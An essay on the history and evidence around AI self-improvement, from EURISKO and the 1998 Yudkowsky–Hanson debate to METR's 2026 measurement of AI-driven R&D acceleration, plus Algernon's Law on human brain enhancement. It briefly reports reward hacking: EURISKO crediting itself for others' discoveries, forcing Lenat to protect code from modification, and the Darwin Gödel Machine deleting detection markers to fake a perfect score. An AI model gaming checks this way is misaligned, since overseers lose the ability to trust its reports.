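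EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller, in which each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. EURISKO then simulated battles between fleets, looked for differences between winners and losers, and turned these into design rules. This took 1,300 hours of computing. Most players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won again in 1982.

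Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. For instance, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave each one 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat also had a large part in the victory. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he went through the results, removed bad rules and rewarded those he liked. He credited 60% of the win to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

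EURISKO also worked on its own code, with less success. It had descriptions of about half of its own functions. It compared two commands that test whether things are equal, found that one was a faster, special case of the other, and began substituting the faster one in its own program. Most such substitutions were useless or caused bugs, but a few were improvements. Lenat also let it change the code that controlled the whole program, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed partly to its inadequate knowledge of programming.

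EURISKO had some access to its own workings because Lenat had laid them out in a form the program could use. Early heuristics contained large blocks of code, and changing these almost always produced something useless. Lenat gradually divided the blocks into small pieces labelled by purpose, until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to three. The same kinds of change then began to produce good heuristics fairly often.

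Lenat also found a heuristic with almost the highest possible score and at first could not see why. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. He had to put some of the code where EURISKO could not modify it, an early example of the problem of controlling a system that can rewrite itself.

### Why it stalled

EURISKO never reached runaway self-improvement. In one 500-hour run on mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristics specific to the branches of mathematics it was exploring. In September 1999 Yudkowsky argued that it failed because a limited set of heuristics can make only a limited set of improvements. Once a program has made them, it may work faster, but it can't improve in new ways. He also thought that the part of EURISKO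 doing the improving was too similar to the part being improved, and that both were too simple.

According to Hanson, Lenat instead concluded that AI researchers had already found most of the big insights and now needed to collect many small pieces of knowledge, which became his project Cyc. Hanson agreed that small insights mattered. If AI depended on half a dozen big ones, he argued, someone could write them on a single page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good as an expert. Yudkowsky replied that the idea behind general relativity fits in two sentences but takes years to understand. He added, "Lenat's wrong," because Cyc had failed at all its major goals. Even if Cyc failed, that wouldn't show that a better EURISKO would have succeeded.

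Yudkowsky knew little about EURISKO at the time. In December 1996 he wrote that he had read popular accounts of it but could not find out how it represented its heuristics. In *EURISKO article obtained*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced that he had one of Lenat's papers, which he had been looking for since he was about fourteen, but he still had not seen the source code. He had posted *Coding a Transhuman AI* 15 months earlier, so he had relied on secondhand reports when he used EURISKO as a precedent.

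Others could not repeat the work from the papers alone. In a discussion under *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, one reader spent half an hour on them without working out what the main loop looked like. Ken Haase was sceptical for another reason. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), a review of this line of research, he wrote that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines close, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

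Lenat later said that he had not kept a copy of EURISKO. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that he had found it in an archive of Stanford's old computer files. Another programmer, seveno4, has published a version, *EURISKO*, that runs on a revived form of the original programming system. Anyone can now examine the program, but in 1998 the case rested largely on one researcher's account of it. Even if accurate, that account supports Yudkowsky's expectation that a seed would get stuck at architecture much more strongly than it supports his hope that the seed would get past it.

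### Systems that learn instead of being written

Yudkowsky expected people to write the first real AI by hand. *The Plan to Singularity* calls for "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding" and rejects the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. The most capable systems since then have come much closer to the approach he rejected. Engineers write a fairly short program that defines a neural network and how to train it. Training then sets billions of numbers, called weights, which hold nearly everything the system has learned.

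A language model can read and edit the short program as well as an engineer can. Its weights are easy to copy or change, but none is labelled "chess" or "grammar", and researchers have only partly worked out what they do. The model has no special insight into them either, so in that respect it is more like a person with a complete map of their own neurons than like the seed AI of 1998. It can still improve itself by changing the software around the network, its training data, or its training process, and researchers tried all three in 2025.

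Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites the software around a language model. It began with the model and a small program that let the model edit files and run commands. The system examined its failures on programming tasks, rewrote parts of that program, and tested the new version. It kept earlier versions to build on, including some that were not the best so far. Over 80 rounds, it gave itself better editing tools and a way to compare several attempted solutions. Its score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the whole gain came from changes to the code around it. Newer models have far surpassed that score.

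At MIT, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues built SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. The model read a passage, wrote notes on what followed from it, and trained on the notes. It also learned from experience which kinds of notes helped. It then answered 47% of questions correctly about a passage it could no longer see, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. The model had improved its own weights without having to understand them. But as it learned from more passages, it got worse at remembering the earlier ones.

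Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to propose changes to programs and kept the ones that scored best on automatic tests. One change made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. This is optimization in Yudkowsky's sense, and it shows that a large improvement to one part may do little for the whole.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed its scoring, as EURISKO had. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop it from falsely claiming to have used tools. They detected these claims using special markers in its output. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers.

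## Whether self-improvement would run away or stall

Max More expected somebody to build an AI of human ability sooner or later, but in a comment quoted in Yudkowsky's "Singularity Analysis", he said that "to move from this immediately to drastically superintelligent thinkers seems to me doubtful". He knew his position was unusual, because most people who heard Vinge's idea doubted that machines would reach human level but readily accepted the jump from there to superintelligence.

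Yudkowsky thought More's objection was the best one raised in Hanson's discussion, because he could try to answer it by working out how an AI would behave. Part of his answer was the AI Advantage, which would put a machine with every human ability above the human level from the start. But a head start doesn't guarantee further progress. EURISKO had a computer's speed and exactness and still ran out of improvements. Whether the objection holds depends on how much each improvement helps an AI find the next one.

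### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Yudkowsky treated an AI's intelligence as the result of its power, which is the computing available to it, and its efficiency, which is how much intelligence its program gets out of a given amount of power. Over a few weeks, power is fixed or at least has a ceiling, even if that ceiling is the entire Internet, so a young seed AI can become more intelligent only by becoming more efficient. A more intelligent AI is better at optimizing its own code, so a gain in intelligence makes it more efficient, which makes it more intelligent still on the same computers.

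He named two points on this path. At a bottleneck, extra intelligence adds hardly any efficiency, so the AI stops improving. At the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence leads to an equal or larger one, so the process sustains itself. He thought the AI would later also be able to increase its own power by designing better circuits or helping to develop nanotechnology.

Some invented numbers, which are not Yudkowsky's, illustrate the difference. Suppose an AI's first round of changes raises its intelligence by 10 points on some scale, and each later round yields half as much as the one before:

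10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20

The AI gains 20 points in all and stalls. Now suppose that each round yields 1.1 times as much as the one before. After ten rounds, the total gain is:

10 × (1.1^10 − 1) / (1.1 − 1) ≈ 159

The eleventh round adds another 26 points, and growth continues. The two cases differ only in the multiplier, the ratio of each gain to the one before. Yudkowsky and More were in effect arguing about how large it would be.

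In Yudkowsky's terms, the multiplier is the efficiency an AI gains per point of intelligence, times the intelligence it gains per unit of efficiency. He placed the bottleneck where the efficiency gained per point of intelligence is close to zero. But the gains also shrink toward zero if the multiplier stays at 0.9, adding up to 100 points in total, or at 0.99, adding up to 1,000. An AI could therefore stall in the mathematical sense and still end up far above any human. A multiplier above one might not last, because the AI could run out of easy improvements.

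The multiplier doesn't determine the speed. Ten rounds might take ten hours or ten years, and More had doubted only an immediate jump.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to get stuck on architecture before it reached human intelligence. Once it got past that, it would "snap" upwards, quickly pass the human level, and halt when it was intelligent enough to produce much faster hardware. He doubted that brute force, such as searching ten times as widely at a tenth of the speed, would be enough to get an AI past a bottleneck in architecture.

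Yudkowsky also conceded a good deal to More. The amount of computing power might matter as much as the design, and the wrong amount could create a bottleneck almost anywhere. If human programmers wrote such efficient code that the AI reached human ability with only a tenth of the brain's computing power, it would have no power to spare and might be no better than its creators at using what it had. Yudkowsky thought such an AI could remain at the human level for years, through two or three further doublings of hardware. He gave ten years as the upper limit, without explaining how he arrived at it. A delay that long would make More right about the immediate jump, though not about what followed.

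### Whether the human level is a barrier

Yudkowsky conceded that it was reasonable to guess that AIs would stop improving at the level all humans share, but pointed out that brains, unlike a seed AI, don't redesign themselves. He also thought the human level was not a ceiling, because he believed that giving more neurons to a mental ability improves it considerably, at least up to double the usual number. A person with the extra neurons would search more widely and with less effort, and would perceive finer distinctions. He suggested that six billion people who know a trillion words between them might learn less about language than an AI that has heard a hundred words and grasped the concept of a letter. He thought brains had stopped growing because the benefit of extra neurons didn't justify the additional food they required, a trade-off that an AI would not face.

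Yudkowsky said he had seen evidence for the claim about neurons himself, but admitted it would be hard to prove without further experiments. Even if he was right, adding neurons is more like adding power than improving design. The claim suggests that minds above the human range are possible, but it doesn't show how well such a mind could improve itself, so the multiplier remains unknown.

### Hanson's question

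*Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a message to the Extropians' list on 7 September, contained the core of this model. The next day, Hanson asked where Yudkowsky's estimate of rapid growth came from, if not from other cases in which intelligence had grown. He wrote that it would be "a very weak argument" to say that superintelligence is unlike anything known and that any estimate is therefore as good as another.

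Hanson thought history offered plenty of relevant experience. People know and can do vastly more than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago, and individual intelligence had risen dramatically even in attempts to measure it apart from social supports. He drew three lessons from this history. First, smarter people are better at making any given improvement, but they have already made the easiest and most valuable ones, so the two effects offset each other. Second, growth is social, with the whole world economy improving together. Third, large, easy improvements are very rare, so most growth comes from accumulating small ones. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of large, easy improvements when nothing else had.

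Yudkowsky answered within about an hour. "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work," he wrote. He rejected reasoning by analogy in this case because nature contains no intelligence that enhances itself. He mainly argued that each gain in intelligence either would or would not produce enough efficiency to sustain further gains. Self-improvement would therefore be very easy or very hard, and the AI would improve slowly only if people were helping it or adding computers.

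Yudkowsky's design gave him a reason to expect a feedback loop, but no way to calculate how strong the loop would be. Two days later he told Hanson that the major gap in the design was how the AI would form symbols, the concepts it would think with. He was therefore predicting the growth of a mind without knowing how an essential part of it would work. Engineers can say how much weight a new bridge will hold because they have tested the steel and watched similar bridges. Yudkowsky had no comparable evidence, and EURISKO, the nearest thing to a working example, had stalled. He didn't claim certainty, and described his argument as "far too rational to be certain".

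The claim that growth must be very easy or very hard is also doubtful. It would take some luck for a multiplier to stay near one if nothing held it there. But if improvements get harder to find about as fast as researchers get better at finding them, as Hanson's first lesson implies, the multiplier may stay near one for a long time. Economies, for example, have grown at moderate rates for generations.

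### Few large insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky used several analogies, although he had ruled them out. He argued that evolution mostly consists of long periods of stability broken by sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe. He said AI research had likewise produced a few great successes amid "a vast wasteland of useless failures". If growth came in leaps even without a feedback loop, he saw no reason why a feedback loop should make it slow and smooth.

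Hanson noticed the change of method. In a reply that Yudkowsky quoted on 10 September, Hanson said that history showed sudden changes in growth rates but not in levels. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, hadn't risen a hundredfold in a few years. If a population that had doubled every hundred thousand years began to double every thousand, that would be a revolution, but its members would see little change in their own lifetimes. Hanson accepted that history suggested faster growth in future, but he thought this fell far short of supporting what he called "AI gods in a few weeks".

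Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where progress in AI comes from. Hanson argued that half a dozen big insights would fit on one page, and Yudkowsky responded by writing such a list, with about a sentence on each of five successes. One was neural networks, in which many small trainable elements capture a pattern without a programmer having to spell it out. He also cited research by the biologist H. Allen Orr, whose model of adaptation had a few major mutations and exponentially more minor ones.

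Neither helps Yudkowsky's case much. Orr's model includes both large and small steps. Nobody could build a good AI after reading the five sentences, as one would expect from Hanson's argument if the details matter. Neural networks have since become the basis of the leading AI systems, so that insight was as important as Yudkowsky supposed, but building those systems took decades of further work and far more computing power.

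Yudkowsky's best reply was that human intelligence, unlike a seed AI's, had never fed back into its own growth. He expressed the difference with a differential equation, y′ = P(y), in which the growth rate of the AI's intelligence (y′) depends on its current level (y). For humans, the rate depended on something outside their own intelligence, such as evolution.

This equation is compatible with every outcome under dispute. If P(y) is 1/y, progress slows as the AI gets smarter, and intelligence rises only with the square root of time. If P(y) is y, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If P(y) is y², intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. Yudkowsky didn't claim to know the function, and said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow the equation. He used it to show why Hanson's comparisons might mislead, and it does that fairly well, but Hanson's request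 for evidence of rapid growth remained unanswered.

### Engelbart's team and Fermi's pile

The two men returned to the argument on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts; "foom" means very rapid self-improvement. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving its own tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He said tools sometimes improve one another especially quickly, but such bursts usually end soon, and no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

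The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create tools that would help his team make better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights that accumulate among a large community of builders and users, and he questioned why a small team of AIs should do better.

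Yudkowsky replied in a comment that the difference was largely what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Because Engelbart's people had better tools each year but the same brains, the case is weaker evidence about an AI that can alter its own thinking. It does count against the idea that a feedback loop is enough by itself, since Engelbart had one and understood it better than almost anyone.

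By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the size of the multiplier as an open problem. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces it by comparison with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that result from each one is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if it is above one. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until he shut it down.

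The reaction grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as fission products decayed. Without them, k was only 0.9946. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. An AI's progress also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If each improvement has to wait for a new chip factory, people will have time to react even if the multiplier is well above one. If the AI can improve itself by rewriting software or taking over more computers, people may have very little time.

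Fermi could predict when his nuclear pile would sustain a chain reaction because he understood uranium and neutrons. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understood thinking that well, and set out three possibilities.

In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below one because problems get harder much faster than minds get better at solving them. If an AI does w units of work to improve itself and the return is only log(w), reinvesting that return adds almost nothing. With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work return 6, and starting again with 1,000,006 units returns 6.0000026.

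In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one, as it seems to have been for the world economy. Any single AI contributes only a little to the total, and growth speeds up gradually as AIs do more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy might eventually double every one to twelve months, but he noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description.

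In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above one and the loop is fast. Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* hadn't taken ten times as long as the step before it, so evolution apparently did not need exponentially more effort for each improvement. He added that people had never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do something equivalent. He called his account of evolution "incredibly oversimplified", but it is still a better answer to Hanson than the one he gave in 1998, because it relies on evidence that other people can check. However, the difficulties evolution faced may not be a good guide to those an engineer would face. The people who made discoveries in agriculture and science also had to make the easy ones first, so Hanson's first lesson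 applies to an AI as well.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a measurement that neither man had. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

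Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

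Such a large contribution from AI favours Yudkowsky, who expected AI to become an important cause of its own improvement. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which also supports his view. In the terms of 1998, growth in efficiency had sped up but growth in power had not. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against More's expectation of a stall near the human level, at least for now.

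Other findings fit Hanson's view better. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's judgement that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that it soon might. For now, though, the improvement comes from people, computers and models working together in a company, not from an isolated seed AI. A doubling in the pace of progress is also a change in growth rate. Hanson had said that history contained sudden changes in growth rate, and had denied only that it contained sudden jumps in level.

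Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped what they found. The measurements cover tasks with clear answers, and METR warns that progress on messier work may be slower.

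### From a doubling to a multiplier

A doubled pace isn't enough to establish whether the multiplier is above one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much help researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR, but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing for training. If the computing grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. For example, if each used to contribute half of the progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

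Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, so that progress on algorithms is proportional to the square root of each:

progress ∝ √(labour × computing)

With the same computing power, doubling the pace of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore put the current figure at around ten times, though she thought it could easily be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve times.

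These numbers support Hanson's first lesson more than Cotra's title might suggest. If ten times the effective labour only doubles the pace, returns diminish steeply, and much of the benefit of better researchers goes into overcoming harder problems. Progress could still run away if AI's contribution to labour grew quickly enough. Cotra thought it might, and that a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year.

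Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, broke the loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He asked whether the loop would speed up even with a fixed amount of computing, which is very close to Yudkowsky's question of 1998. METR's findings made him think the first stage was much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, because a shortage of computing for experiments hadn't prevented a doubling but might still become a problem later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, in which case researchers couldn't find or use them without more computers. He saw a little evidence that the third stage was stronger too, with research effort more productive than he had thought.

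Overall, Davidson thought an explosion was moderately more likely than before but "far from inevitable". He was much more confident that AI would soon be able to do all of the research. That would not guarantee an explosion, because each advance could make the next one harder even if AIs replaced every human researcher.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubted that AI assistance was the main cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited that change to help from AI, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If AI had since doubled the pace again, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as they were before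 2024. Instead, each company seems to have had one doubling, and Anthropic's may have come from making the same discovery later.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and it too credited reasoning models. A single discovery with such a large effect would fit Yudkowsky's picture of big insights and sudden leaps, but it would not be evidence of a machine improving itself, because people made the discovery. METR accepts part of this explanation. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and it credits AI mainly for the present pace.

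A single discovery should move progress to a new, steady rate, while compounding help from AI should keep the rate rising. In nostalgebraist's reading, the sparse public data on both companies fit a new, steady rate. Anthropic's faster progress had lasted only about a year when METR measured it, which is too short a time to tell whether the rate was steady or still rising.

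## Why evolution leaves few simple ways to improve a brain

Engineers can try things nobody has tried before to improve an AI, but mutation and natural selection have been at work on the human brain for millions of years. In 1996 Yudkowsky argued that few simple improvements to the brain were left. He called this Algernon's Law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", in which an operation makes the mouse and a man named Charlie extraordinarily intelligent. The mouse then deteriorates, and Charlie learns that he will too. Yudkowsky thought Charlie would have been more convincing as a genius if he had deduced his fate before the mouse deteriorated. Charlie could have reasoned that if such a simple operation had no drawback, a mutation would have done the same thing long ago.

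### What the law claims

Yudkowsky stated the law as "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage," meaning that such a change would, on balance, leave its carriers with fewer surviving descendants.

The argument starts with mutations, which keep altering the genes that build the brain. If one of them had made people much smarter without any drawback, and intelligence helped people survive and raise children, its carriers would have had more descendants than their neighbours. After enough generations, everyone would have had the mutation. So if a simple change would make people much smarter and they don't already have it, it probably has a drawback that outweighed the benefit.

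The essay describes the brain as being at a local optimum, so any small change would make it worse, although a large one might make it better. Brains had grown enormously in the recent evolutionary past, but Yudkowsky thought the major mutations had already happened and only a slow rise in average IQ was still under way. He concluded that simple improvements had hidden drawbacks, because he doubted the other explanation, that the brain's parts had become too dependent on one another to change. Many of the main mechanisms seemed too new for that.

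Yudkowsky softened the wording of Algernon's Law over the years. His first announcement covered any simple enhancement of the human mind, however small. By May 1997 he had added the word "major", and in 2002 he wrote only that such a change was "probably" a disadvantage. He never thought the law was absolute, and he believed people could get round it, though not by accident. He compared it to Murphy's Law, which has exceptions but which he thought every bridge designer ought to know.

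### A cost to genes or a cost to people

In May 1997 the Extropians discussed nootropics, drugs meant to improve thinking. Sandberg wrote that a nootropic with only good effects was very unlikely, though he might take one that improved his working memory at the expense of perception, under certain conditions. Carl Feynman, another list member, replied the next day that Algernon's Law ruled out a drug with no side effects.

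Bowling (1997), in *Algernon and Nootropics*, objected that Feynman had read too much into the law, which puts no limit on a person's intelligence and implies only that enhancement will lower the fitness of that person's genes. As an Extropian, Bowling considered the fitness of his genes "a non-issue, if not an annoyance". Five months earlier, John K Clark (1996) had drawn a similar distinction about long life in *Algernon's Law ?*. He argued that a mutation that kept the body in good repair for centuries might never spread, even if people who had it valued it, because selection acts on genes.

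Bowling's objection is correct, and it considerably weakens the law as a warning. The law gives a reason to expect an enhancement to have some evolutionary disadvantage, but not one that the person would mind. Someone who becomes so absorbed in mathematics that she never has children has had no reproductive success, but she may not suffer at all. An enhancement that causes seizures probably both reduces reproductive success and causes suffering.

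*Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1997) described three ways in which greater intelligence might reduce fitness. First, a mob might lynch the genius, or the genius might decide that some things matter more than reproduction. Yudkowsky noted that science-fiction writers were fond of this idea, but he doubted that it would often be the whole explanation. Second, there might be a biological limit. For example, a drug might double the speed of neurons but make them use eight times as much energy. That could have been ruinous for a hunter-gatherer, but he thought modern medicine could probably help a patient cope with it. Third, strengthening one mental ability might weaken another.

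He considered this last possibility the main point of the law, and illustrated it with search trees. A tree that branches in two at each step, ten steps deep, has about a thousand endpoints. If each endpoint takes one neuron, a second thousand neurons add only one more step:

2^10 ≈ 1,000  and  2^11 ≈ 2,000

Doubling the neurons made the search only 10% deeper. He then supposed that two abilities use a million neurons each. The first searches ten steps deep with four branches at each step, and the second searches five steps deep with sixteen branches at each step. If the first took all of the second's neurons, its depth would increase from 10 to about 10.5. If the second took all of the first's neurons, its branches per step would increase from 16 to a little over 18. Either way, the person would lose one ability completely for a slight gain in the other.

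Yudkowsky offered this for the sake of discussion, and its conclusion depends on the choice of a search tree. If an ability improved in proportion to its neurons, the same transfer would double it, and some people might accept the loss. His essay recommends surgery to make such a trade in a few volunteers. He thought humanity could solve more problems if some people were exceptionally good at one kind of thinking, even if they were poor at others.

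As natural evidence, he cited hyperlexia, a condition in which children read words far earlier than usual but have trouble understanding speech and getting along with other people. He called it the archetypal case of his law. The pattern fits the law, but it doesn't show that reading improved by taking resources from speech, because a single disturbance in development could cause both the early reading and the trouble with speech.

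The law was more useful for suggesting what to test. In August 1997 Sandberg mentioned that giving choline, a nutrient, to pregnant rats improved their offspring's spatial memory, and wondered whether pregnant women should take it. Yudkowsky said he would be nervous, and asked why the body wouldn't supply enough choline by itself. That October, Sandberg described a double-blind study in which drugs called ampakines improved several kinds of memory in healthy volunteers without affecting their alertness or movement. Yudkowsky guessed that the drugs would impair memory for the order of events, and skills such as catching a ball. Sandberg replied that the researchers had tested finger tapping and crossing out digits on a page. Neither is much like catching a ball, so the guess remained open. The law has a weakness here, because a believer can always propose a drawback that nobody has measured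 yet.

### Changes a surgeon could make and evolution could not

Clark thought it very unlikely that a single mutation could greatly increase intelligence without a drawback. But he thought this reasoning failed completely for an improvement that needed two mutations. If the first was slightly harmful alone, it would usually disappear before the second arrived. He contrasted evolution with a mechanic changing a worn tyre. The mechanic can take the old tyre off even though this briefly makes the car worse, but evolution has no foresight, so each step has to be beneficial on its own.

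Hook (1997), in *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, gave an example from Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker*. The nautilus, a relative of the squid, has an eye like a pinhole camera. A smaller hole would give a sharper image but let in less light. A lens would solve the problem, and almost any slightly curved, translucent material would be an improvement, yet the nautilus has never evolved one. Hook concluded that the way its embryo develops prevents this, and that similar barriers might have kept the human body from making some useful drug. In a second message, Hook added that the light receptors in the human eye are wired backwards, which probably makes vision slightly worse. Correcting this would interfere with too much else in the eye's development.

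The novelist Damien Broderick had made the point more bluntly the previous December. Broderick (1996) observed that natural selection never produced heart transplants either, and that anaesthetists would have been wrong to give up because no mutation had already abolished surgical pain. An improvement can therefore be "simple" in two senses, which a commenter on *Subject X17's Surgery*, a later forum post about one of Yudkowsky's short stories, called "physically easy" and "genetically easy". A surgeon could find an operation routine even though no mutation could do the same, for example if it used a material that no cell can make or had to fit the particular shape of one adult's brain.

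By 2002 Yudkowsky had largely accepted this. He said the law applied to changes that could easily have occurred as a single mutation, or through an obvious series of small steps, at any time over a long period. He wanted people to use it to find enhancements that evolution could not have reached. In this form the law is much harder to dispute but rules out much less. It covers a drug that only raises the level of something the brain already makes, but it mostly doesn't apply to implants.

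### The evolutionary optimality challenge

A decade later, Sandberg returned to the subject with Bostrom in *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008). They turned the law into a question, the evolutionary optimality challenge, for anyone proposing an enhancement: why have people not already evolved to be that way? If there is no good answer, the enhancement probably has a drawback that its supporters have missed. They described three kinds of good answer.

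**Changed trade-offs.** People now live in conditions very different from those in which they evolved. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns the share is 60%. When food was scarce, the benefits of a larger or more active brain might not have justified the extra energy it used. People can now eat more, and a Caesarean section can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal. A treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy would therefore meet the challenge of explaining why evolution had not already made the change.

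Human values differ from what evolution selects for, because people want things that do not increase the number of their descendants. Contraception is the plainest example. Humans did not evolve a convenient way to switch off their fertility because it would have left them with fewer descendants, so its absence is no reason to suspect a hidden medical harm. This argument adds a condition to Bowling's point. The person proposing an enhancement has to identify the loss of fitness and judge it acceptable. If they can't think of any, they should worry that the loss will turn out to be a serious side effect.

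**Evolutionary restrictions.** Some improvements could not evolve. The appendix easily becomes infected, and before modern surgery the infection was often fatal. But a smaller appendix is even more likely to become infected, so people whose appendix had begun to shrink would have been worse off. Evolution may have kept the organ because it could not remove it in one step, as a surgeon can.

The case is weaker for some popular enhancements, such as caffeine and the drug modafinil, which keep people awake. One might argue that sleep mainly saved energy that modern people can spare. But sleep has other functions that biologists understand poorly, so Bostrom and Sandberg advised caution. Even with a good explanation of why evolution had not already made a change, they thought only trials could establish that an enhancement worked.

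An updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), suggests that better abstract reasoning might be worth having even if it left less of the cortex for smell, navigation or detecting motion. Yudkowsky had proposed a similar trade in 1996. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked the same question in the title of a 2011 paper, "Why Aren't We Smarter Already". The *'Algernon's Law' directory*, a reading list, includes their paper alongside research on how much energy a growing brain needs.

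### Whether evolution had time to look

Another possible restriction is a lack of time. Bostrom and Sandberg worked out how long a helpful mutation takes to spread from one in 10,000 copies of a gene to half of them. If it increases the number of surviving offspring by a fraction s in each generation, the time in generations is roughly:

ln(9,999) / s ≈ 9.2 / s

A trait with an advantage of 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread through a population, while one with an advantage of 10% takes only 92 generations, or 2,300 years. The ability to digest milk as an adult has been spreading for 5,000 to 10,000 years, since people began keeping dairy animals, and many people still lack it. They can take the missing enzyme as a pill, which is a simple enhancement with no obvious drawback.

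Finney (2002) thought evolution might well have missed some simple ways to increase intelligence. He estimated that human ancestors began to diverge from other apes in intelligence about a million years ago, or perhaps 50,000 generations. Bacteria that divide every hour go through that many generations in about six years.

A rough calculation, which is not Finney's, suggests that he was partly right. An ancestral population of 10,000 people would have carried 20,000 copies of each gene. If a particular useful change to one letter of DNA occurs in one copy in 100 million each generation, it would have appeared about once every 5,000 generations, or about ten times in 50,000 generations. Most new mutations, even helpful ones, die out by chance while they are still rare. In the standard mathematical model, a mutation with a 1% advantage survives this stage about 2% of the time, and one with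 a 10% advantage about 18% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten would have survived is therefore about 18% for the smaller advantage and 85% for the larger.

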